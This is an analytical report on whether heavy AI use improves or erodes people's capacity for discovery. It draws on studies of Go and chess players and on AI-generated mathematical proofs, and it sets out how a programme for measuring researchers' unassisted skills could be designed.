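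Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by finding the first move at which its sequence of moves so far matched no earlier game in their records, then subtracting that move's number from 60. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the first ten had not, the game scored 50. Scores had fallen slowly for decades, since new sequences become harder to find as records accumulate, but they jumped after AlphaGo.

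The paper's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, but the evidence for that is weaker. Before AlphaGo, the move that broke with precedent was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, closing most of the gap, so players had evidently become better at leaving known sequences. But each game has only one novel move. Over 60 moves, it contributes about 1.1 points of improvement and the other 59 contribute about 35, so novel moves account directly for only 3% of the gain. A good early departure may also make later moves easier to play well, an effect not counted here. Shin and colleagues leave the question of whether novelty improved decisions to future research.

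### Whether players only memorised openings

Players clearly copied AI to some extent, and they might have memorised its openings without learning anything more general. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large database of professional games, reports that after 2016 players' moves matched AI's choices much more often in the first 50 moves, but only a little more often later in the game. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a study of 749,190 moves, also found the largest gains early in the game.

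Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation in several ways:

- They left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every sequence on record, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, which a memorised sequence wouldn't cover. Those replies improved as well.
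- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo. If people had been replaying AI games, their moves would no longer have counted as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players were only reciting whole openings. They are less able to rule out memorised local patterns, because a familiar corner can appear in an otherwise new position. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also still be its close second choice. But a player who knows which pattern suits which position has still learned something they can use without AI.

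Choi and colleagues report that younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI improved more. The difference between countries strengthens the case that AI was responsible, since better coaching in general wouldn't obviously follow access to AI. The difference between age groups is harder to interpret, because younger players may learn faster or may have had fewer habits to unlearn. The data end in 2021 and include few professionals who learned the game with superhuman AI from the start, so they provide little evidence about never-skilling.

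### Playing more like the machines

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured the style of professional play up to 2026 rather than its quality. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as a network, in which two of them are strongly linked if adding a stone somewhere on the board tends to change KataGo's forecast for both. They defined *tension* as the network's leading eigenvalue, which grows when many parts of the board depend on one another. For example, four areas joined by links of strength 1 have a tension of 1 if they form two separate pairs, and 3 if every area is linked to all the others.

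Tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its pre-2008 level. Tension in professionals' games is now close to that in games played by Leela Zero, a strong AI program. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that AI helped people drop old habits and stop simplifying positions too early.

That may be right about the years after 2016, but the rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were still weaker than professionals, so professionals were unlikely to have learned it from them. High tension is also not the same as skill, because beginners' games have more of it than games of random moves. In close games, people's error rates rise as fights accumulate, while those of the programs in the comparison seem to stay low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions than their predecessors did, but not to handle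 them as well as programs can.

Cerioli and colleagues also cite research that links AI in board games to convergence on fewer patterns. Other research they cite shows that professional openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo and then stabilised. The burst of novelty could therefore have been players moving from one set of conventions to another. This would resemble the story-writing experiment, in which AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike.

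### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Go professionals worked out for themselves what to learn from AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess players specific ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

First they searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns associated with plans of several moves. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if another AI program could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games. They then found chess positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters as puzzles.

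The grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred move and calculations for the same positions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. The table gives the number of puzzles solved, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
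| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lessons and 24 of 52 (46%) afterwards. One concept involved provoking a weakness in the opponent's pawns before carrying out a plan. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before and two of four afterwards. Another concept favoured gaining space over winning back material. A grandmaster who studied that one found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

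The experiment had no control group, so practice on any difficult puzzles might have helped as much. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and there were so few that two or three lucky answers would noticeably change a player's score. A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Some grandmasters mentioned that move in their comments and then rejected it, so they may have learned to notice an idea but not to trust it. The improvement in all four players is still encouraging, since they were among the best in the world and had little left to learn from other people.

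### What a game with a score can teach about research

Go and chess show that heavy use of AI in training doesn't have to reduce what people can do alone. They also show that people can learn from answers that come without reasons. But several features of games make learning easier than in most research.

Go players can get quick and reliable feedback from AI. A player who doubts KataGo's move can try another and see the estimated winning chance within seconds, while a biologist who doubts an AI system's hypothesis may need months of experiments to test it. Researchers can also use KataGo's estimates to compare play in 1950 with play in 2021 on one scale, but nothing similar exists for research papers.

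The rule against using AI during matches may matter more. A professional who copies AI in training without learning from it will lose matches. A scientist can use AI in the actual work, so the reward for learning is smaller. In the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people stop making the effort to learn under these conditions. The improvement in Go is therefore better evidence that people can learn from superhuman AI than that scientists will do so.

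Games also leave out much of what discovery requires. The rules define winning, so nobody has to decide which question is worth asking or whether the score measures the right thing. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, points out that AI seems most capable in fields where even the hardest questions have checkable answers. By that standard, mathematics lies between games and most of science, since a computer can check a proof but not whether the theorem matters.

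### Results that specialists could build on

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the result. This is good evidence that they understood the proof, because improving a result usually requires knowing which parts of the argument are essential and which are wasteful.

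A result in theoretical computer science followed a similar course in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that no method could solve it for *n* numbers in substantially fewer than about *n*² steps, or find the shortest paths between all pairs of *n* points in a network in substantially fewer than about *n*³. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, then simplified and strengthened the proof. The exponents fall only to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method would save about 1% of the steps. The result matters because computer scientists had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, and must now reconsider those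 arguments.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on October 6, seems to have given specialists a new idea. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is about as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Recognising that a construction is new requires understanding it fairly well. A harder test is whether specialists can use it on other problems, and two months after the release is too soon to judge that fairly.

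### The Riemann hypothesis: proved before anyone understood why

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected pattern. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they also made sure the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole.

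People therefore knew that the theorem was true well before they knew why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said an ordinary written version was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000.

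Alpöge did contribute to the discovery. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises an account in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This case shows that a person can guide a search without understanding every step of its result.

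De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose that a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from. The Lean code isn't yet a proof by that definition. The dispute is partly about what the word "proof" means. The hypothesis is proved in the sense that matters to anyone whose theorem assumes it, and Yates notes that there are hundreds of such theorems. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians also want proofs to teach them something, and checking the code doesn't do that.

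There may also be less to learn from the proof than people expected. Many thought it would take a deep new insight, but Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador compares it to the deep searches that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Zador is not a mathematician, and it is early to judge a proof that nobody has read in full.

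### Mathematicians' hopes and fears

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, predicted this situation in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), four months before the Riemann proof. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having the community digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. These stages used to advance together, so the number of solved problems was a fair proxy for the rest. AI speeds up the first two far more than the last two, and Tao expects correct proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. A backlog had already begun to form in a public database of Erdős problems, which held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for.

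Better AI writing may not solve this. When people write a proof, they leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao worries that AI can remove these signs, leaving text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". As a young mathematician, he learned a great deal by struggling through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers. That is one exceptional reader's experience, but it fits the finding that smooth practice can feel more effective than it is.

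The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, is the most widely supported statement of mathematicians' concerns. It grew out of a workshop of about 60 people. Michael Harris, who helped write it, describes the drafters' relations to AI as extremely varied on his blog, Silicon Reckoner. The drafters say that mathematics produces understanding and judgement as well as theorems. They fear that researchers will choose questions because AI can handle them, that the field may permanently lose some of its broader understanding, and that students and early-career mathematicians will often suffer most. Among other things, they ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for correctness and credit the earlier work behind a result.

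The Declaration's website lists 2,616 signatories, which shows that the concern is widespread but not what share of mathematicians hold it, because people who disagree don't sign. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) collects statements from prominent mathematicians. It isn't a poll either, but it shows how some still do part of the work themselves when they use AI. Martin Hairer tries to find faults in AI output and rewrites it in his own words. Jacob Tsimerman uses AI to speed up routine work and checks the results independently.

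Henry Yuen (2026) described "a complicated mix of feelings" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, after AI settled a quantum computing problem in August that he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. McBurnett is more hopeful, and cites an essay by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who expect competition over who proves a theorem first to give way to explanation, teaching and vision. (Etingof has consulted for Anthropic but says he formed these views before that.) If universities start rewarding explanation, people will have a stronger reason to absorb AI results, because mathematicians who are still rewarded for new theorems may have more to gain from prompting the next proof than from understanding the last one.

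### Signs that people have absorbed a result

Four things would suggest that mathematicians have absorbed a machine's result: shorter proofs by people, teaching material, new theorems that people derive from it, and correct explanations without AI. McBurnett's list of what happened within ten days of the Riemann announcement provides early counts for the first three.

| Sign | Riemann proof, by early December 2026 | Why it may mislead |
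|---|---|---|
| Shorter proof | A version of about 300,000 lines, down from 17 million | Claude helped to write it |
| Teaching material | A 265-page exposition, a 45-page outline, a 73-page account and an interactive map | AI drafted at least the exposition and the 73-page account |
| Follow-up theorems | An extension to whole families of number fields | AI did much of the work, and the result depends on three other published theorems |
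| Correct explanation without AI | No count, though experts have begun to give talks | Speakers can rehearse, and audiences may not follow |

The shorter version makes human understanding more realistic. Someone who could study 1,000 lines a day would need over 46 years for the original and about ten months for the new one. But AI can now produce the first three signs almost unaided. Dunn (2026), *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, a website that teaches the hypothesis with interactive pictures, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as its author, working at the request of a Yale biologist. A reader may learn a lot from it, but its existence is weak evidence of what mathematicians understand. Before AI, a good exposition was strong evidence that its writer understood the proof.

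The 73-page account states exactly which steps it takes on trust, and other accounts could do the same. Researchers could count those steps over time. If the best human-checked account of a proof takes 80 of its 200 main steps on trust in December and 20 a year later, people have probably made progress. The count would mean more if people had to explain each step they removed from the list.

People can clearly judge answers faster now with AI's help. Also on November 20, Alessandro Masullo released a separate 940-page claimed proof, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Journal referees would probably have taken far longer. But this was assisted performance, so it doesn't show how many of the ninety could have found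 the fatal step alone.

That leaves the ability to explain a result without AI as the best sign. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the number theorist's talk on the Riemann proof in Cambridge on December 1. But attendance only measures interest. A better test would let other specialists choose steps of the proof and question the speaker about them.

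Heidari and Mohseni accept that a community can understand something its members grasp only in parts, so no single person has to show that they understand the whole proof. Suppose a proof has ten parts and the community has ten specialists. If they can all explain only the first part, nobody can explain the other nine. If each can explain a different part, the community can explain the whole proof, but it loses that ability as soon as one specialist retires. Counting how many people can explain each part would therefore reveal more than counting how many experts say they understand the proof.

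## How a measurement programme could be set up to give an answer

Explaining results is only one part of the capacity for discovery, so a programme to measure AI's effect on that capacity would need several indicators. People can get better at posing questions while getting worse at judging answers. The table compares the main candidate indicators. The lags are rough estimates of how long a change in ability would take to show in each one.

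| Indicator | What it can detect | Lag | What else moves it | How easy it is to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per researcher | Output | About 1 year | AI drafting, splitting studies, limits on submissions | Very easy |
| Novelty score | Distance of papers from earlier work | 1–2 years | Writing style, a new scoring model | Easy, with odd wording |
| Disruption index | Whether later authors stop citing older work | 6 years or more | Longer reference lists, gaps in databases | Fairly easy, by citing obscure works |
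| Topic breadth of a field | Range of subjects under study | 1–2 years | Shared methods, standard phrases, stray records | Hard for any one author |
| Citation diversity | Range of works that authors cite | 1–2 years | Longer reference lists, AI suggestions | Very easy, by adding references |
| Finding hidden errors without AI | Judging answers | Under 1 year | Effort, tiredness, easier tests | Hard in a supervised room |
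| Blind ratings of questions written without AI | Posing questions | Under 1 year | Raters' tastes, fashion | Fairly hard |
| Oral examination without AI | Explaining and defending work | Under 1 year | Nerves, language, lenient examiners | Fairly hard, though people can rehearse |
| Years to a first independent result | Independence | 5–10 years | Job markets, authorship customs | Fairly easy, by leaving a supervisor's name off |
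| Number of people who can explain a result | The community's understanding | 1–3 years | How much attention the result gets | Fairly hard |

Tests taken without AI pick up changes in ability quickly and are hard to game, but they cost a lot per person. Publication data are cheap and cover almost everyone, but many things besides ability affect them. For example, Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average number of references per paper is rising in all five disciplines they studied, and that the rise has sped up in the health and life sciences. They suggest that biomedical researchers may have begun using AI to search the literature. Longer reference lists can lower the disruption index and slightly raise citation diversity even if nobody's ability has changed. A sensible programme would use publication data to spot changes and then use tests to check whether they reflect a change in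 ability.

### Regular tests for working researchers

A random sample of researchers could spend two hours a year in a supervised room without AI. They could look for errors in a short paper without knowing whether it contained any, plan an experiment, and write down three questions worth asking about an unfamiliar dataset.

They could also state how likely each of their judgements was to be right. These answers are commonly marked with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Tracking these scores would help show whether AI users become overconfident, as the argument about illusions of understanding predicts.

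The tasks should require transfer, meaning that people apply a skill to something they haven't practised on. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tests *near* transfer by having people solve a puzzle-like game with AI and then a similar one without it. A programme for researchers should also include more distant tasks. A chemist who uses AI to interpret spectra could interpret a new spectrum, then check a different kind of chemical evidence, then look for a flaw in an ecology paper. If the chemist did worse only on the spectrum, the loss would be narrow.

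Tests in different years must also be equally hard. One solution is to give half the sample test A this year and test B next year, and the other half the reverse. If B is harder, it will then lower both years' averages equally.

Retests after several months would help show whether a drop in performance is a lasting loss or a lapse in attention, which is still the main uncertainty about the Polish colonoscopy results. If AI users score 6 points below the comparison group on their first day without AI, but only 1 point below after a month of working without it, most of the loss was temporary or quick to repair.

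How well people pose questions can't be scored with an answer key, so experts have to rate the questions without knowing who wrote them or whether AI helped. *Dr. Claw* (2026), which tests an AI workspace for scientists, had raters score work blind at three stages, from the idea to the finished paper. But the study included only seven participants, all doctoral students in AI, and they reported from memory on the work they had done without AI. A better study would collect questions from all participants under the same conditions and have several experts rate each one. Other researchers could later try to answer a random sample of the questions to check the experts' ratings.

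*AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should study a scientist and an AI agent as a pair, and points out that the cost of human studies limits rigorous evaluation. Studying the pair is the right way to measure assisted performance, but the programme also needs to test the scientist without the agent.

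### Introducing tools at different times

Most researchers can already use a chatbot, so it would be hard to recruit many who never have. A programme can still compare people who get a new tool now with people who get it later. Suppose 60 laboratories want the same AI agent. A lottery gives it to 20 of them in January, 20 in July and 20 the following January, and everyone takes a test without AI every six months. Each test compares the laboratories that have the agent with those still waiting for it.

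A waiting list might also reduce the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, since everyone eventually gets the tool. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and randomising people instead of tasks. Randomising people stops them from holding back the tasks they want AI for, but it gives those who dislike working without AI more reason not to take part.

The main weakness of a waiting list is that the comparison ends when the last laboratory gets the tool. To study longer periods, a programme could let every laboratory use AI and randomly assign some of them to work one day a week without it. This would show whether regular practice without AI preserves skill, which is probably more useful to a laboratory head than knowing what would have happened if AI had never existed.

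Another option is to make AI use easier for some people without forbidding it to others, much as Wu and colleagues did by varying the cost of help with logic puzzles. Suppose a university gives a random half of its researchers free access to an agent. In that half, 80% use an agent regularly, compared with 50% in the other half, and the half with free access scores 0.06 SD lower on a test taken without AI. If the offer affects scores only by changing use, then among people who use an agent because of the offer, using it lowers scores by an estimated 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 SD. But the study would need thousands of people to detect the 0.06 SD difference between the halves.

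Fan proposes linking people's AI conversations, with their consent, to their results on later tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. The tests would need careful design, as a pilot analysis of existing records showed. The 181 students in it scored much higher on assignments done with AI available than on supervised exams without it, but Fan couldn't attribute the gap to AI because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes.

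### A protocol for testing how people judge claims

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a detailed protocol for one part of the capacity for discovery, judging whether a claim is true. It has four steps:

1. Everyone judges some claims without AI.
2. Researchers randomly assign people to one of four activities. Some practise with an AI that gives its verdict first. Some practise with an AI that shows evidence and requires a judgement before revealing its verdict. Some practise without AI, using the same sources. The rest do something unrelated for the same length of time.
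3. Straight afterwards, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, with AI available for a random selection of them.
4. After a delay, for example 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI.

The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* is the difference between the two groups' scores in the last step. The *Tool-Removal Cost* is how much better people do in the third step with AI than without it. Despite its name, the second doesn't measure lost skill, because a large gap may just mean that the AI is good.

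Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which people who practised with AI later judge 70% of claims correctly without it. People who practised alone also score 70%, and people who didn't practise score 60%. The Tool-Removal Cost is 20 points. AI practice produces a gain of 10 points over no practice. It produces no extra lasting skill compared with practising alone, and Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". An experiment with only one of these comparison groups would show only one of these two results.

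The third step gives the AI groups extra practice and advice, which could affect their scores in the fourth. Trattner therefore suggests that a randomly chosen part of each group skip the third step, although this requires more people.

An earlier study that Trattner describes shows how a fixed task order can undermine such a design. The study randomly assigned 552 American adults to one of the two kinds of AI or to practice with sources, and 474 returned after a median of eight days to judge 16 new health claims. In the immediate check, people always had AI for the first four claims and never for the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the verdict-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. Tiredness may explain some of the fall, so the study can't isolate the effect of removing the AI.

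On the delayed test, the odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high in the evidence-first group as in the verdict-first group, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.00. The study therefore didn't establish either that one design was better or that the two were about equally good.

The AI in that study was also always right. This made the comparison cleaner, but the study couldn't test whether people learn to catch an AI's mistakes, which may be the skill researchers need most. Trattner recommends varying the AI's correctness separately when error detection matters. In a version for scientists, the claims could be results from recent papers in their field, some of which the organisers had altered.

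### How many people a study needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference of 0.3 SD requires about 175 people per group, 0.2 SD about 390, and 0.1 SD about 1,570. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, because studies of everyday use will probably find smaller effects than tightly controlled experiments. Fan expects this to require thousands of people.

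Adjusting for scores from before the study can reduce these numbers. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, the required number falls by 0.7², or 49%, from 390 to about 200. Assigning whole laboratories raises the number, because people who work together tend to have similar scores. With 10 people from each laboratory and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' scores, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 390 to about 740. Measuring each laboratory before and after it gets the tool offsets some of that increase.

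Adding participants to a study can't make up for having too few test tasks. If everyone looks for errors in the same two papers, even a study of 10,000 people mainly measures how well people find the errors in those two papers.

### Dropout, secret AI use and changing tools

If 20% of people drop out, a study that needs 175 per group at the end must start with about 219 per group. The more serious problem is that people who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 AI users would average 60 points, but 20 of them, who would average 45, find the test discouraging and don't return. The remaining 80 average almost 64, so AI appears to have helped. Researchers should report how many people left each group, compare their earlier scores, and recalculate the result under several assumptions about how the missing people would have done.

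People in the comparison group may also use AI secretly. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use AI or other outside sources when they had to work alone, but a request doesn't prevent it. *Designing Against Deskilling* ends its August 2026 experiment with an honesty check, which helps if people admit what they did. Supervision can prevent cheating during a test, but it can't stop a researcher from using AI at home in the months between tests.

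Secret AI use in the comparison group makes the two groups more alike. If AI lowers scores by 0.3 SD and 20% of the comparison group use it as much as the AI group does, the measured difference shrinks to 0.24 SD. The study then needs about 273 people per group at the end instead of 175. If 20% drop out, that means starting with about 340 per group. Leaving the secret users out of the analysis could introduce bias, since they may be the busiest or least confident people. It is better to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to and estimate the amount of secret use from usage records or anonymous questions.

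AI tools change before a long study can finish. During METR's second trial, programmers began using agents and working on other things while the agents ran, so some found it hard to say how long a task took. A programme could keep its results current by enrolling a new group every six months and comparing people only within their own group. If it instead froze the tool for everyone, in two years it would be measuring the effects of an outdated tool. The organisers should also record which version each person used.

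### When an indicator becomes a target

Indicators become less reliable once people benefit from raising their scores. Suppose a funder prefers proposals with high distinctiveness scores, and replacing ordinary terms with odd ones adds 10 points. A proposal with a conventional idea can then go from 55 to 65 and beat a more original one that scores 62 in plain words. If half of all applicants do this, the field's average rises by 5 points, and someone comparing the years would conclude that researchers had become more original even though their ideas had not changed.

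Wording can change quickly even without such a reward. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", a word typical of early ChatGPT prose, was almost absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. They think it fell because of both newer models and authors' growing awareness of AI-sounding text. Authors who drop a word to avoid sounding like a chatbot could also change their wording to look original.

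A programme can protect its scores by publishing them only for large groups of papers or people. It could also have a model rewrite every abstract in the same plain style before scoring it, and ask experts to read a random sample. If the distinctiveness score rises while the experts see no change, the score probably no longer measures distinctiveness.

Tests without AI would also measure ability less well if the results affected careers, since people would practise for the test or avoid taking it. Fan's rules for students would suit researchers too. Under those rules, people can refuse the test without penalty, a research team rather than teachers or disciplinary bodies holds the results, and nobody uses the results for important decisions about individuals.

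### Deciding in advance what would count

With ten indicators and several groups, someone can always find a number that supports what they already believed, so the organisers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before they collect any data. For example, they might ignore differences smaller than 0.1 SD and count a gain or loss only if its whole 95% interval lies beyond that margin. The table lists rules of this kind.

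| Pattern | Tests without AI, relative to the comparison group | Indicators for the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | A gain in posing, answering or judging, with no loss in the others | Range of questions and number of people who can explain results hold steady or rise |
| Erosion | A loss in at least one, still present after six months, with no gain in the others | Any |
| Shift of skills | A loss in some skills and a gain in others, both still present after six months | Hold steady or rise |
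| Individual gain, community loss | A gain in at least one, with no loss in the others | Range of questions or number of people who can explain results falls |
| No material change | All differences smaller than 0.1 SD | Hold steady |
| Unresolved | Anything else, including intervals that cross the margin | Any |

A study large enough to find harm may be too small to rule it out. If the true loss is 0.3 SD, about 390 people per group give an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval shows a loss greater than 0.1 SD. If AI has no effect, the usual test for showing that the difference is smaller than 0.1 SD needs about 1,700 people per group. A programme with 390 per group would therefore usually produce an "unresolved" result if AI were harmless, and both critics and enthusiasts could claim that result as support.

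The organisers also have to decide which skills matter. Some, such as sorting peptides by hand, may no longer be worth testing. They could reasonably give most weight to finding errors and choosing questions, because people need those skills even when AI does the rest.

Indicators that cover a whole field could be compared between fields that adopted AI quickly and fields that adopted it slowly. Every year, experts could take 500 papers from each field and count how many different questions the papers address. If the counts had moved in parallel before AI was adopted, a larger fall in the fast-adopting fields would point to AI as the cause.

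Fan sets demanding standards for concluding that AI does harm. Researchers should find that the more thinking people hand over to AI, the worse they do later without it. The pattern should hold at several sites and after allowing for differences between people, and a randomised experiment should support it. Fan thinks the effects will most likely vary with the person, the task and the kind of help. The rules should therefore name in advance the groups of most interest, such as doctoral students.

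### Who already monitors AI in science

Several public bodies have begun to monitor AI in science, but mostly by tracking how much researchers use it. The UK ran a national survey that closed on September 4, 2026. According to Newcastle University's *UK National AI in Research Survey*, it covered researchers' use of AI, the barriers they face and their attitudes. RAND Europe's *AI in research* lists the possible erosion of research skills among the concerns behind the project and says later rounds are expected to repeat the survey. Repeated surveys will provide data on how AI use changes, which is needed to study its effects, but they can't show whether people's skills have changed.

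The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) promises to monitor the uptake of AI with indicators such as publications, scientific AI models, datasets and skills, and to report by the end of 2027. The skills it aims to expand are mainly in using AI. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (DSIT) supports shared benchmarks for AI models but includes no equivalent benchmarks for researchers.

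Research funders already support some work close to such a programme. UKRI, the UK's national research funding agency, has announced £4 million for 29 early-career researchers in the UK, the US and Canada (*International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science*). The Sloan Foundation is contributing $1.5 million for six of them (*Metascience & AI Postdoctoral Fellowships*). The British projects listed by UKRI (2025) include one by Emma Gordon on how to evaluate researchers' understanding of work they did with AI, and one by Joseph Shingleton that deals partly with the loss of professional skills among people who write research software. Megan Crawford plans to test how generative AI affects higher-order thinking in scientific forecasting.

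UKRI and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving jointly fund the *Metascience research grants*, which invited proposals until April 2026 on whether AI helps or hinders scientific progress, how to validate indicators, and how people behave when judged by metrics. Projects can cost up to £250,000, or £350,000 with an international partner, and last at most two years. Two years is long enough for a staggered introduction of AI with retests, but far too short to follow doctoral students until they become independent researchers.

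The largest opportunity may be DSIT's plan to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers in AI for science over five years. A study needs to enrol about 980 people to detect a difference of 0.2 SD if 20% drop out. The programmes could measure an effect of roughly that size if they randomly varied how much work students did without AI in their first two years and tested everyone annually. They would need earlier test scores to offset the statistical power lost because students in the same programme are similar, and the organisers would have to set up the randomisation before the students arrived.
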